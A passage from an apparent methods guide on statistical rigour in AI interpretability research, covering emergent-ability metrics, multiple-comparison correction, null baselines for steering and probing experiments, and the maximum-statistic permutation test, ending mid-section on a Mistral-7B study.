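*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) complicates the idea that a continuous metric makes progress smooth and predictable. It compared models by their overall training loss instead of their size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The probability they gave the right answer, which is a continuous metric, showed the same threshold. Improvement past the threshold was gradual, so the result is better evidence that the ability has a real starting point than that it appears suddenly.

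Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) asked why multiple-choice scores are so hard to forecast, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* On one science exam, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. When they measured that probability relative to the wrong options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. A model can assign more probability to the right answer than before and still get the question wrong, because the probability it assigns to a wrong answer rose faster. Switching to the Brier score, a continuous measure of how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, did not restore the relationship.

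More recent work suggests that chance differences between training runs explain some of the jumps. Graphs of ability against size usually show one trained model per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models with hundreds of different seeds and found that the same task could show a sudden jump with one seed and steady progress with another. At some sizes, the models split into those that had learned the task and those that hadn't, and the chance of learning it rose gradually with size. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so exact-match scoring did not cause it. When a sweep involves training, every seed therefore belongs in the search record.

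Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed models of five sizes through training, with ten seeds for each size. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed tiny and then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next. Larger models jumped earlier and more often. A plot of probability can hide earlier progress, since it doesn't visibly show a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand. However, the researchers also copied attention patterns, which govern how a model uses earlier tokens, from just after the jump into the version just before it. This recovered most of the ability, which is good evidence of a real internal change. The models were small, with at most 410 million parameters, and the jumps happened during training, whereas Wei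 and colleagues' original claim was about model size.

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes testing a jump in scores by scoring the same models with both the original metric and a continuous one, such as the log-probability of the right answer. If the jump disappears under the continuous metric, the original metric created it, but a jump that remains is evidence of a real change. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports jumps in several continuous measures at once while a small model was training.

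So the metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* also concludes. Researchers don't yet know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model. A sudden change can still be predictable. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a method that predicts when a particular ability will appear in small models, about 15% of the training run in advance. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 39 of 40 runs, but the method requires knowing an internal warning sign for that ability, and nobody has shown that it works on the largest models.

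In a sweep, researchers should choose a metric that fits the claim and log every other metric they tried. Exact match suits a claim that a model gives correct answers. It is a poor basis for claiming that a large model has an ability and a small one lacks it, because models that get 90% and 70% of tokens right score 35% and 3% on ten-token answers. But a more sensitive metric may measure something other than the capability, as in the earlier "bread" example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests checking whether a claimed ability persists across changes of metric, prompt and data subset, and whether a mechanism inside the model supports it.

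### How wide the set of tests should be

Even with a complete record, researchers must decide which tests to correct together. The narrowest common choice is to correct within each figure. A figure usually addresses one question, and it seems odd for evidence about layers to become weaker because the same paper also compares two grading prompts. But correcting this way lets a team spread one search over several figures. If five independent figures each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%.

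Correcting across the whole paper prevents this, and it suits the way people read, since the abstract usually features the best result. But it penalises thoroughness, because a team that adds three experiments faces a stricter threshold than one that leaves them out or publishes them separately.

The widest option is to count every search in a whole research programme, including those by other laboratories. This makes some sense, because if 20 teams look for a capability that doesn't exist and each tests for it once at the 5% level, at least one will probably get a significant result, and a team that does is the most likely to publish. But nobody knows how many unpublished searches there have been, and under this rule a result would become less significant every time someone else ran an experiment.

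The choice of which tests to count matters less when the effect is strong. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 50 concepts and a 2% chance of guessing each one correctly, a setting then needs 6 correct answers to pass in a set of 60 tests, 7 in a set of 420, and 10 in a set of 88,000. A model that names half the concepts would pass easily in any of these sets, but one that names only 6 passes only if the team can justify counting just the 60 tests.

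The most defensible set of results to correct for usually includes every result that the team would have accepted as support for the claim, regardless of which figure it appears in or whether it reached the paper. For a claim that the capability appears at some setting, the set therefore includes results from abandoned prompts and concept lists. A claim about a different capability gets its own set, but if the abstract promotes whichever of several claims succeeded, those claims belong in one set. No correction can account for unknown searches in other laboratories, but a planned test of the winning setting on new concepts avoids most of the problem.

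## Choosing what the result is compared with

Even after a team corrects for the size of its search, a real effect may have a mundane explanation other than the capability. To rule out such an explanation, the team has to compare its result with a case where the explanation still applies but the capability is missing.

Suppose the team from the example sweep also asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. At a setting fixed in advance, the model answers "yes" on 30 of 50 trials with an injection and never without one. But it also answers "yes" 24 times when the team injects random vectors of the same size, and 22 times when the team injects the original vectors and asks whether Paris is in Germany. Disturbing the model seems to make it say "yes" to all sorts of questions, and the gap between 30 and 24 could easily be chance.

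Each of these comparisons tests a different null hypothesis, so readers can learn little from a significant result until they know which comparison the team used. The table lists nine options. A *block* is the set of weights in one layer.

| Comparison | What it preserves | What it destroys | Extra cost | Mundane explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Model, prompt and scoring | The injection | One set of runs per prompt | The model gives this answer anyway |
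| Random vector of matched size | Layer and amount of disturbance | The vector's meaning | New runs for every random vector | Any disturbance this large has the effect |
| Vector of a different concept | Disturbance by a meaningful vector | The match between concept and answer | Often none, if the team can rescore old answers | Any concept has the effect |
| Unrelated question with a known answer | The injection and the answer format | The link between injection and question | One more run per injection | The injection biases the model towards "yes" |
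| Shuffled labels | Activations and label frequencies | The link between them | Retraining the probe for every shuffle | Luck |
| Control task with arbitrary labels | Inputs and label frequencies | Any meaning in the labels | Training another probe | The probe memorised its examples |
| Randomly initialised network | Architecture and input text | Everything the network learned | Repeating the analysis on each random network | The input or the architecture produces the result |
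| One re-randomised block | All the other weights | What that block learned | Repeating the analysis for each block | The result doesn't depend on that block |
| Random rotation of the activations | Their lengths and the angles between them | Their alignment with individual neurons and later layers | Almost none | Any other set of axes would do as well |

### Comparisons for steering experiments

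Running the prompts with no injection shows how often the model gives the answer anyway. The example sweep needs only two of these baselines, one for each prompt, because layer and strength make no difference when nothing is injected.

This baseline can't separate the meaning of a vector from the side effects of disturbing the network, so the team also needs vectors without a meaning. To make one, it draws a list g of random numbers from a normal distribution and rescales it to the length of the concept vector v:

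random vector = ‖v‖ · g / ‖g‖.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) gives a detailed example from the small language model Qwen3-1.7B. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a long list. Researchers call these directions features and usually label each by reading the texts that activate it most. The study picked three features, labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer and wonder. Subtracting any one of them at moderate strength left answers to practical questions intact. Subtracting all three at once sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe or a set of instructions, but with made-up codes in place of the content. An automatic detector found this placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs.

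Any push that large might have had the same effect. To test this, the researchers steered the model with 50 random directions, scaled to distort the activations about as much as the three features did. The activations grew to 1.58 times their normal length under the random vectors and 1.50 times under the features. In both cases, their cosine similarity to the original activations was 0.64, where 1 would mean no change in direction. The detector flagged 6 of 2,400 outputs (0.25%) under the random vectors, compared with 9.7% under the features. On the recipe prompt alone, it flagged 2 of 400 under the random vectors and 4 of 12 under the features. Most of the six outputs flagged under the random vectors were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)", while none of the seven flagged under the features was an ordinary phrase in brackets.

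The random vectors also did damage, but of a different kind from the three features. They cut the variety of the model's vocabulary to 65% of its normal level, and 8.5% of the outputs broke down, mostly into loops, compared with 4.2% when the researchers subtracted the three features. The random vectors would have looked worse than the features if the researchers had counted broken outputs instead of placeholder text.

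Matching the size matters because the sum of several vectors is usually longer than any one of them. Here, the sum was 1.91 times as long as a single feature. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added the three features instead of subtracting them, philosophical vocabulary appeared in 89% of answers to practical questions. With a single feature at the same nominal strength, it appeared in none. But when they doubled the single feature's strength to produce a similar distortion, the vocabulary appeared in 56% of answers, so most of the original gap came from the difference in size.

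The result partly replicated on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. Subtracting three features broke 21% of practical answers, and subtracting one at matched size broke 12.5%. With 24 outputs each, that difference could easily be chance. Random vectors of that size broke none of 120 outputs. The evidence that these features differ from random directions is therefore fairly consistent across models, but the evidence that three features do something one can't is weaker.

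Comparison with a random vector may still be too weak a test, because the model probably makes little use of most directions. Comparison with the vector of a different concept is a stricter test. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose five other sets of three features that were active on practical prompts but unrelated to philosophy, and matched them for length. When these features were removed, none of the 360 outputs contained placeholder text, although between 8% and 54% of the outputs for each set broke down in other ways. The placeholder text is therefore unlikely to be a general effect of removing three meaningful features.

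In the example sweep, this comparison needs no new trials, because the team has already injected all 50 concepts. It can shuffle the list and score each answer against the concept now assigned to that trial, which will only occasionally be the one injected. If K of the 50 answers name something on the list, each of those has a 1 in 50 chance of matching, so the average number of matches is K/50. That is at most 1 match in 50 trials, which is one way to justify the 2% chance rate used so far.

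The spread around that average depends on how often the model repeats its answers. If "ocean" is on the list and the model answers "ocean" every time, it scores exactly 1 in every reshuffle and never reaches 4. If it gives 50 different concepts from the list, it reaches 4 in about 1.9% of reshuffles. Reusing the model's actual answers accounts for this repetition, but it doesn't help with the earlier "bread" problem, which needs a different measure.

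For a yes-or-no claim, the team should also keep the injection and change the question, as Lindsey did. The injection must not affect the new question's correct answer, but the model's answer should be about as easy to sway as it was on the original question. A model is probably more confident that Paris isn't in Germany than that nobody has injected a thought, so a mild bias towards "yes" might change only the second answer. It helps to include some questions that are difficult for the model, and some whose correct answer is "yes". If the injection causes both wrong "yes" answers and wrong "no" answers, it is reducing accuracy generally and not just biasing the model towards "yes".

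### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A probe needs different comparisons, to test whether its accuracy reflects the activations or something else. The simplest is to shuffle the labels among the texts and retrain the probe. This keeps the activations and the share of each label the same, but removes the link between a text's activations and its label.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used shuffling to check the search that had led them to their features. They measured the average activity of each of about 32,000 features in philosophical answers and in practical ones. The largest difference was 31.55. They then divided the answers into groups at random 200 times, and the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never came close to 31.55. The real search's largest difference came from the feature ranked fifteenth overall. The philosophy-of-mind feature, which ranked first, had a difference of only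 11.87. The test is still valid because it compares the best result of the real search with the best result of each shuffled search, a method covered in the next section.

The shuffled comparison is also easy to beat. Answers about consciousness and answers about tomato soup differ in topic, so some feature was almost certain to tell them apart. Shuffling removes the difference in topic along with every other difference, so the comparison can't show whether a feature represents anything more specific than topic.

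A more careful shuffle preserves a simpler pattern that could explain the result. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will rescue an answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The paper therefore shuffles labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled versions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average advantage was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

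Shuffling can still miss a probe that memorises. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A powerful probe might simply learn which word it is looking at and remember that "table" is usually a noun. To measure this, they gave every distinct word an arbitrary tag, drawn at random from the real tag frequencies, and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The probe can't learn these tags from grammar. It has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores *selectivity*:

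selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the large neural network can learn nonsense almost as well, so its accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking it to 10 hidden units made it much more selective while barely reducing its accuracy. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably help.

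Other researchers dispute how to interpret these scores. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike language. A real tagger must decide whether "love" is a noun or a verb in each sentence, while the control task gives the word the same tag everywhere, so the best solution is memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its score on the real task, even though other tests suggested that the method learned very little by itself. Activations that identify the word already contain everything needed for the control task, so a probe may score highly on it without learning much itself.

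*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels. This accounts for how hard the labels are to learn, without tuning the probe for selectivity. Low selectivity is a warning that the probe could have memorised its answers, but it does not prove that it did.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Even a selective probe may be picking up information that was already in the input text, so researchers also compare trained networks with random ones. An early comparison of this kind used image classifiers.

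A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that supposedly determined a network's answer. A map that explains what the network learned should change if the network's weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replacing the weights from the output backwards. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained network.

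For some methods, the result depended on how the researchers measured similarity. Maps from integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomized several layers, so they looked convincing. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, stopped matching those in the original maps almost immediately.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise the labels, and it reached over 95% accuracy on its training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. This test is a stricter version of label shuffling, but it requires a full training run, which is infeasible for a large language model.

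Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Researchers often score them by having a language model describe each feature, then checking how well the description predicts where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. The two sets of autoencoders often had similar scores, especially for the larger models. When the researchers replaced the input with random noise, the scores fell almost to chance, which suggests that much of the features' apparent meaning comes from the text.

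A different measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. Heap and colleagues checked whether each feature responded to many different tokens or just one or a few. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random models they mostly remained tied to particular tokens. They concluded that high scores don't establish that a feature is interesting, but explicitly did not conclude that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

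Randomising part of the analysis method is a different test from randomising the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) fixed some parts of the autoencoder at or near random values and trained the rest. The restricted versions came close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on probing with a few features (0.69 compared with 0.72), and matched them on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 compared with 0.72). The trained parts had plenty of chance to adapt, so these results don't show that the features are meaningless. The paper also used artificial data with known features. Three of the four designs tested there reproduced 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7% to 9% of the features, so a design can score well without finding the right features.

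### Three experiments with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the random-network comparison into a formal test. The researchers run the same analysis on the trained network and on many randomised ones, then count how often a randomised network does at least as well. They tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each.

The first was whether a film review is favourable. They averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences, trained a linear probe at every layer and tested it on sentences left out of training. Probes on the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they weren't significantly better than probes on the random networks at any layer. A researcher who compared only with guessing could have reported that every layer of BERT represents sentiment, even though random weights gave much the same accuracy.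 Training may still have produced a modest improvement that the test couldn't detect, since the trained network's lead over the random ones was larger in later layers.

For the second task, the researchers probed individual tokens in 500 sentences for their part of speech. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only those layers were significantly better than the random networks. The advantage over the random networks was much smaller than the advantage over always guessing the most common tag.

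*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. A network's *embeddings*, the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer, already reveal a good deal about parts of speech, and this information survives a pass through random layers. If a layer doesn't beat a random network, the experiment hasn't shown that training added anything at that layer. The layer can still contain the information, and later layers may use it.

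The third experiment revisited a claim that language models contain a map of the world. The researchers gave place names to Pythia-160m, a small language model, and trained probes to predict latitude and longitude. This time, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above. They measured success with R², the share of the variation in coordinates that a probe accounts for.

The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, so much of the "map" was there before the first layer. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. In the trained model, R² rose slightly, and by the final layers it was about 25 standard deviations above that of the random networks. The difference is real, but the standard deviation measures only how much the random networks varied, which was very little, so the gain in R² is a better guide to how much the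 layers contribute.

This result depended on keeping the embeddings. If the researchers had randomised them too, they could have shown that the model learned something about geography, but not whether it did so in its embeddings or its later layers.

### Changing one block or rotating the activations

If a result survives when just one block is randomised, it doesn't depend on what that block learned. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised one layer at a time, Guided Backpropagation again produced almost the same maps.

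If the result disappears when a layer is randomised, the interpretation is less clear, because later layers now receive activations unlike any in training and may fail for reasons unrelated to the claim. A team that randomises layer 20 and finds that the model can no longer name concepts might have broken the model's ability to write English. The team should therefore check performance on an unrelated task, and repeat the test at other layers to see whether the effect is specific to layer 20.

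Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) discuss this problem for inputs in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*. To test whether part of an image matters, they replace it with something plausible, because a network's response to a strange patch of grey may be a poor guide to how it handles real pictures. In a photograph of two impalas, replacing the animal on the right lowered the network's confidence in "impala" from 90% to 31%. Replacing the one on the left, the only one a popular explanation method had picked out, lowered it by less than one percentage point.

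Burns and colleagues also warn against a null hypothesis that is bound to be false. Changing almost any input to a neural network changes its output slightly, so with enough precision a researcher can always reject "this input has no effect". They instead ask whether the output is surprising compared with the outputs for plausible replacements of that input. Steering experiments should use the same kind of comparison, since any injected vector changes the activations a little.

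Randomly rotating the activations changes less than replacing the model's weights with new ones. Multiplying all the activations by a random rotation matrix preserves their lengths and the angles between them, but mixes up the individual neurons. This makes it a suitable comparison for a claim that one particular neuron stands for a concept. Researchers rotate the activations, search the new axes for the best match to the concept, and repeat this with many rotations. If the best rotated axis usually matches the concept as well as the best neuron does, the neuron has no special link to the concept.

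For a linear probe that the team retrains after the rotation, this comparison is useless. A linear probe scores an activation h by multiplying it by a list of weights w, and

w · h = (Rw) · (Rh).

A new probe trained after the rotation can make exactly the same predictions, because its weights can be rotated to match. The trained and rotated versions will therefore score the same, however much the network has learned. The team can learn something about a probe from a rotation only if they keep the probe's weights fixed, and even then they learn only that the probe depends on direction.

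*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that rotations, shuffled labels and re-randomised blocks don't require retraining the model and often need no more than one extra pass through it. Limited compute is therefore rarely a good reason to leave them out, although repeating a whole sweep many times can still take a lot of compute.

### Is a random network a fair opponent?

A random network is too easy to beat when the claim is about behaviour. A language model with random weights produces gibberish and will never name an injected concept, so beating it proves nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls ruling out artefacts that also appear in random networks a low bar, and recommends several nulls matched to the claim. For steering, the informative comparisons are with other vectors in the same trained model.

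Comparing a probe's accuracy only with its accuracy on a random network can be misleading, because the two can be similar for different reasons. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with a network that had ELMo's word embeddings but untrained layers above them. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy in ELMo and 96.3% in the untrained network. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on a control task that gives each word a random label, differed more, at 31.4 points for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network. Probes on the untrained network could rely on recognising words, which was harder in ELMo's second layer, so the similar accuracies probably had different sources. Using both the untrained network and the control task as comparisons is therefore more informative than using either alone.

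The choice of data also matters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that a map may stay the same after randomisation because the task leaves it little room to change. If each picture contains a single object, a sensible map and a crude one will both highlight that object. The researchers built images with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these images because its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. This is a good reason not to reject a method after one failed test, but it doesn't validate maps already published for ordinary photographs, where the method can produce a convincing picture from a random network.

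A network can also be made random in more than one way, and *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results depend on the randomisation technique. Heap and colleagues found that copies with random weights drawn to match the mean and variance of the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the model with its actual starting weights did. Matched weights usually make the test stricter because they rule out the explanation that training only changed the scale of the activations. A team that tries several kinds of random network and reports the weakest has searched for a favourable comparison, so the search record should include this choice.

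Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still computes something. It may preserve or even strengthen patterns in the text, and an autoencoder that finds those patterns may be describing the network correctly. In that case, the fact that a feature is easy to describe doesn't show that the network learned it.

### Matching the comparisons to the claim

A team should choose its null to match the claim it wants to make in its abstract. The sets of comparisons below are minimums. Whichever comparisons a team uses, it needs to run the same search on the null cases and rival models as on the real case.

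| Claim | Minimum set of comparisons |
|---|---|
| A probe can read a property from the activations | Shuffled labels and a control task |
| The network learned to represent the property | The same two, plus randomly initialised networks |
| Layers above the embeddings add to the representation | The same, plus networks with trained embeddings and random layers |
| One neuron stands for a concept | Shuffled labels and random rotations, repeating the search for the best axis each time |
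| Injecting a concept has an effect specific to that concept | No intervention, random vectors of matched size and vectors of other concepts |
| The model notices or reports an injection | The same three, plus unrelated questions with known answers |
| A particular layer is necessary for a behaviour | Re-randomising that block and others, with an unrelated task to check for general damage |
| An analysis method reveals what a network learned | Randomly initialised networks, plus a version of the method with its own parts fixed at random |

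## Testing the best result of a sweep

Even with a good comparison, a team still has to correct for its search. The *maximum-statistic test*, or maximum test, does this by comparing the team's best score with the best scores from equally large sweeps in which the effect is absent. Running hundreds of these sweeps would take a lot of compute, but the team can often imitate them by shuffling the labels on results it already has.

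### The maximum test

The test has five steps:

1. Calculate the score at every setting and note the highest.
2. Shuffle the labels once, and use the same shuffled labels at every setting.
3. Recalculate all the scores and keep only the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Call the number of repeats B.
5. Count how many of the B shuffled maxima are at least as high as the real one. Call this number b.

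The p-value is then

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

If 299 of 9,999 shuffled sweeps do at least as well as the real one, p is 300/10,000, or 0.03.

*Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on brain-scan statistics, explains why the test keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%. At least one score in a sweep passes a threshold if and only if the highest score does. So if only 5% of shuffled maxima reach the threshold, the chance of any false positive is 5% when no effect is real.

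The statisticians Westfall and Young set out this kind of correction in a 1993 book. Holmes and colleagues brought permutation tests to brain imaging in 1996, and Nichols and Holmes made them accessible with worked examples and free software in *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002). Particle physicists use the same idea to correct for the look-elsewhere effect. When they search a range of masses for a bump that would reveal a new particle, they calculate how often chance would produce a bump that large anywhere in the range, not just at the mass where they found it.

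Each shuffled sweep has to repeat every choice that helped the team pick its result. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) tests four *attention heads*, units within a layer that carry information between tokens, in the language model Gemma 4 31B. The researchers had selected these heads by switching heads off, and all four ranked among the top 38 of 192 heads at copying text. When the researchers shuffled the copying scores among the heads, p was 0.0013. But they could also have used a different score or cutoff, so they repeated the test and let each shuffle use the best of three scores and three cutoffs. That raised p tenfold, to 0.0133, which is still significant.

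A randomization test that doesn't repeat the selection step can make noise look significant. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) picks out four of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model, because they seem to check whether a word has already appeared. The researchers drew 10,000 random groups of four heads, and none had an average score as high as the chosen four. But the top four of 144 heads would beat nearly every random group even if all the scores were noise. A valid test would select the best four heads again in each shuffled dataset. The paper's Bonferroni-corrected tests of individual heads are better evidence.

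### Why the formula adds 1

The added 1 counts the real data. If the labels make no difference, the real data's score is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores, which include those from the B shuffles. The chance that it ranks first is 1/(B + 1), which is also the smallest p-value the test can give.

Many researchers use b/B instead, which can be exactly zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this produces too many false positives. With 20 simulated datasets and a threshold of 5%, the false positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. More shuffles shrink the error for a single test, but it becomes serious when there are many tests. If a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, and none of the genes has an effect, about 30 will still get a p-value of zero. No correction can remove them, because multiplying zero by the number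 of tests gives zero.

The formula also determines how many shuffles a team needs. At a 5% threshold, a team that calculates a separate p-value for each of 100 settings and applies a Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less, which takes at least 1,999 shuffles. The maximum test gives one p-value for the whole sweep, so 999 shuffles are enough, though more make the result steadier.

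Phipson and Smyth treat each shuffle as a fresh draw of null data, which isn't quite right because every shuffle reuses the same results. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, give a proof that accounts for this reuse. The proof requires that undoing an allowed shuffle, or doing two in a row, always gives another allowed shuffle.

The condition fails if a team discards every shuffle that leaves a concept matched to its own trial, because applying two shuffles in sequence can put some concepts back where they started, even if each shuffle moves every concept. With the 50 concepts in the example sweep, discarding those shuffles would make the shuffled scores only slightly too low whenever the real score was high. But Hemerik and Goeman warn that restricted sets of shuffles can sometimes produce far too many false positives.

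The test is also somewhat strict because scores are whole numbers. In the example sweep, if the settings are independent, the best of 100 null scores reaches 5 out of 50 about 27% of the time and 6 out of 50 about 4.7% of the time. No score gives exactly 5%, so the team has to use 6 as the threshold.

### One shuffle for the whole sweep

The settings in a sweep overlap, so their lucky results tend to coincide. Using the same shuffle for every setting preserves this tendency, whereas separate shuffles would remove it and make the sweep look like a larger search than it was.

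Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 100 settings give the same 50 answers, each answer names a different concept from the list, and 4 are right. If the team uses the same shuffle for every setting, all 100 scores change together, and the maximum reaches 4 in about 1.9% of shuffles. If it shuffles each setting separately, the 100 scores vary independently, and the maximum reaches 4 about 85% of the time. The first analysis, in which the result looks significant, is correct because the team has in effect run only one test.

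The main advantage of shuffling over a formula is that the team doesn't have to assume a pattern of similarity between results, because a shared shuffle keeps the real pattern in the data. The cluster tests that Eklund and colleagues examined failed because they assumed the wrong pattern of similarity between voxels.

### When the labels are interchangeable

Shuffling is valid only if the labels are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that rearranging the observations leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014, *Permutation inference for the general linear model*). A team can usually arrange this when it designs the experiment. *LISA improves statistical analysis for fMRI* explains that task labels are interchangeable if the experimenter randomised them and spaced the trials far enough apart, even though brain images taken at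 different times aren't, because each resembles the ones just before it. For concept injection, a team can run each trial in a new conversation and assign the concepts at random. If it injects 50 concepts one after another in the same conversation, an early answer can influence later ones.

Some answers are related to each other. For example, if the team tests each concept three times, the three answers aren't independent, so the team should keep them together when it shuffles.

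At other times, the team should shuffle only within blocks. Suppose half the concepts are concrete words and half are abstract, and an injection reveals only which kind of word was injected. A model that guesses at random among the 25 words of that kind is right 4% of the time instead of 2%. If the team shuffled the whole list, the shuffled scores would average 2%, and the model's higher score would look like evidence that its answers track the concept. If the team shuffles concrete and abstract words separately, the shuffled scores also average 4%, so only a model that distinguishes concepts within a kind will tend to beat them.

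A significant result shows that the labels weren't interchangeable, but *Statistical inferences under the Null hypothesis* points out that it doesn't show why. The cause could be a small effect on every concept or a large effect on a few unusual ones, and looking at which answers were right can help distinguish the two.

A variant called *sign flipping* handles paired results. Suppose the team measures each concept twice, once with its own vector and once with a random vector. If the choice of vector makes no difference, the two results are interchangeable, so the team can swap them at random. Each swap reverses the sign of the difference between them. The team must make the same swaps at every setting. With 12 pairs there are 2¹² = 4,096 arrangements, so a computer can try them all.

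### Settings with different amounts of noise

Taking the maximum makes sense only if scores are comparable across settings. If some settings are much noisier than others, they will produce most of the maxima in the shuffled data and hide real effects at other settings.

Suppose the team saves time by testing 10 of its 100 settings on only 10 concepts each, then compares all the settings by percentage. In about 15% of null sweeps, at least one of those 10 settings will score 20% or more by luck. A fully tested setting that gets 9 out of 50 right (18%) would therefore not be significant, although the chance of any one such setting scoring that high by luck is less than one in a million.

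The usual remedy is to standardise the scores. At each setting, the team subtracts the average shuffled score and divides by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores:

z = (score − shuffled mean) / shuffled standard deviation.

The team converts both the real scores and the shuffled ones to z-scores this way, then takes the largest z in each sweep. If the model always answers "ocean" at some setting, the score there is the same in every shuffle, so its standard deviation is zero. That setting can't provide any evidence, and the team can leave it out.

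The team could also convert each score to a p-value and keep the smallest from each sweep. Mandl and colleagues' minP adjustment does this, which suits their problem because different analyses of one dataset may produce scores in different units. Winkler and colleagues caution that this version may miss more real effects because permutation p-values can take only a limited number of values.

### Shuffling the concepts in the example sweep

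To extend the previous section's shuffle from a single setting to the whole sweep, the team randomly reassigns the 50 concepts to the 50 trials, applies the same reassignment at all 100 settings, rescores the answers and keeps the best score from any setting. This requires no new runs of the model. The team already has 5,000 answers and only needs to know which of the 50 concepts each one would count as naming. If another language model does the grading, that could mean up to 250,000 judgements, but many answers will be duplicates, which need grading only once. After that, each shuffle only requires looking up results in a table.

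If the best real score is higher than nearly all the shuffled maxima, the answers at one or more settings track the injected concept better than chance can explain. That rules out both random guessing and a tendency to favour a few common words regardless of the injection.

A tiny p-value doesn't show whether the model noticed anything. A model that merely blurts out the injected word, as in the earlier "bread" example, would also get one. More shuffles won't help, because shuffling breaks the link between vector and answer whether that link comes from noticing or from blurting.

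To test the claim that a model detects injections, the team shuffles the labels "injected" and "not injected" across trials. This tests whether "yes" answers are more common when there is an injection. It doesn't rule out that injections make the model say "yes" to everything, so the team still needs the unrelated questions.

### A search through Mistral-7B

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) applied the maximum test to a large search inside Mistral-7B, a language model with 32 layers. Some researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents. Robbani wanted to know whether the model's activations for two demographic groups are similar when the groups hold similar opinions.

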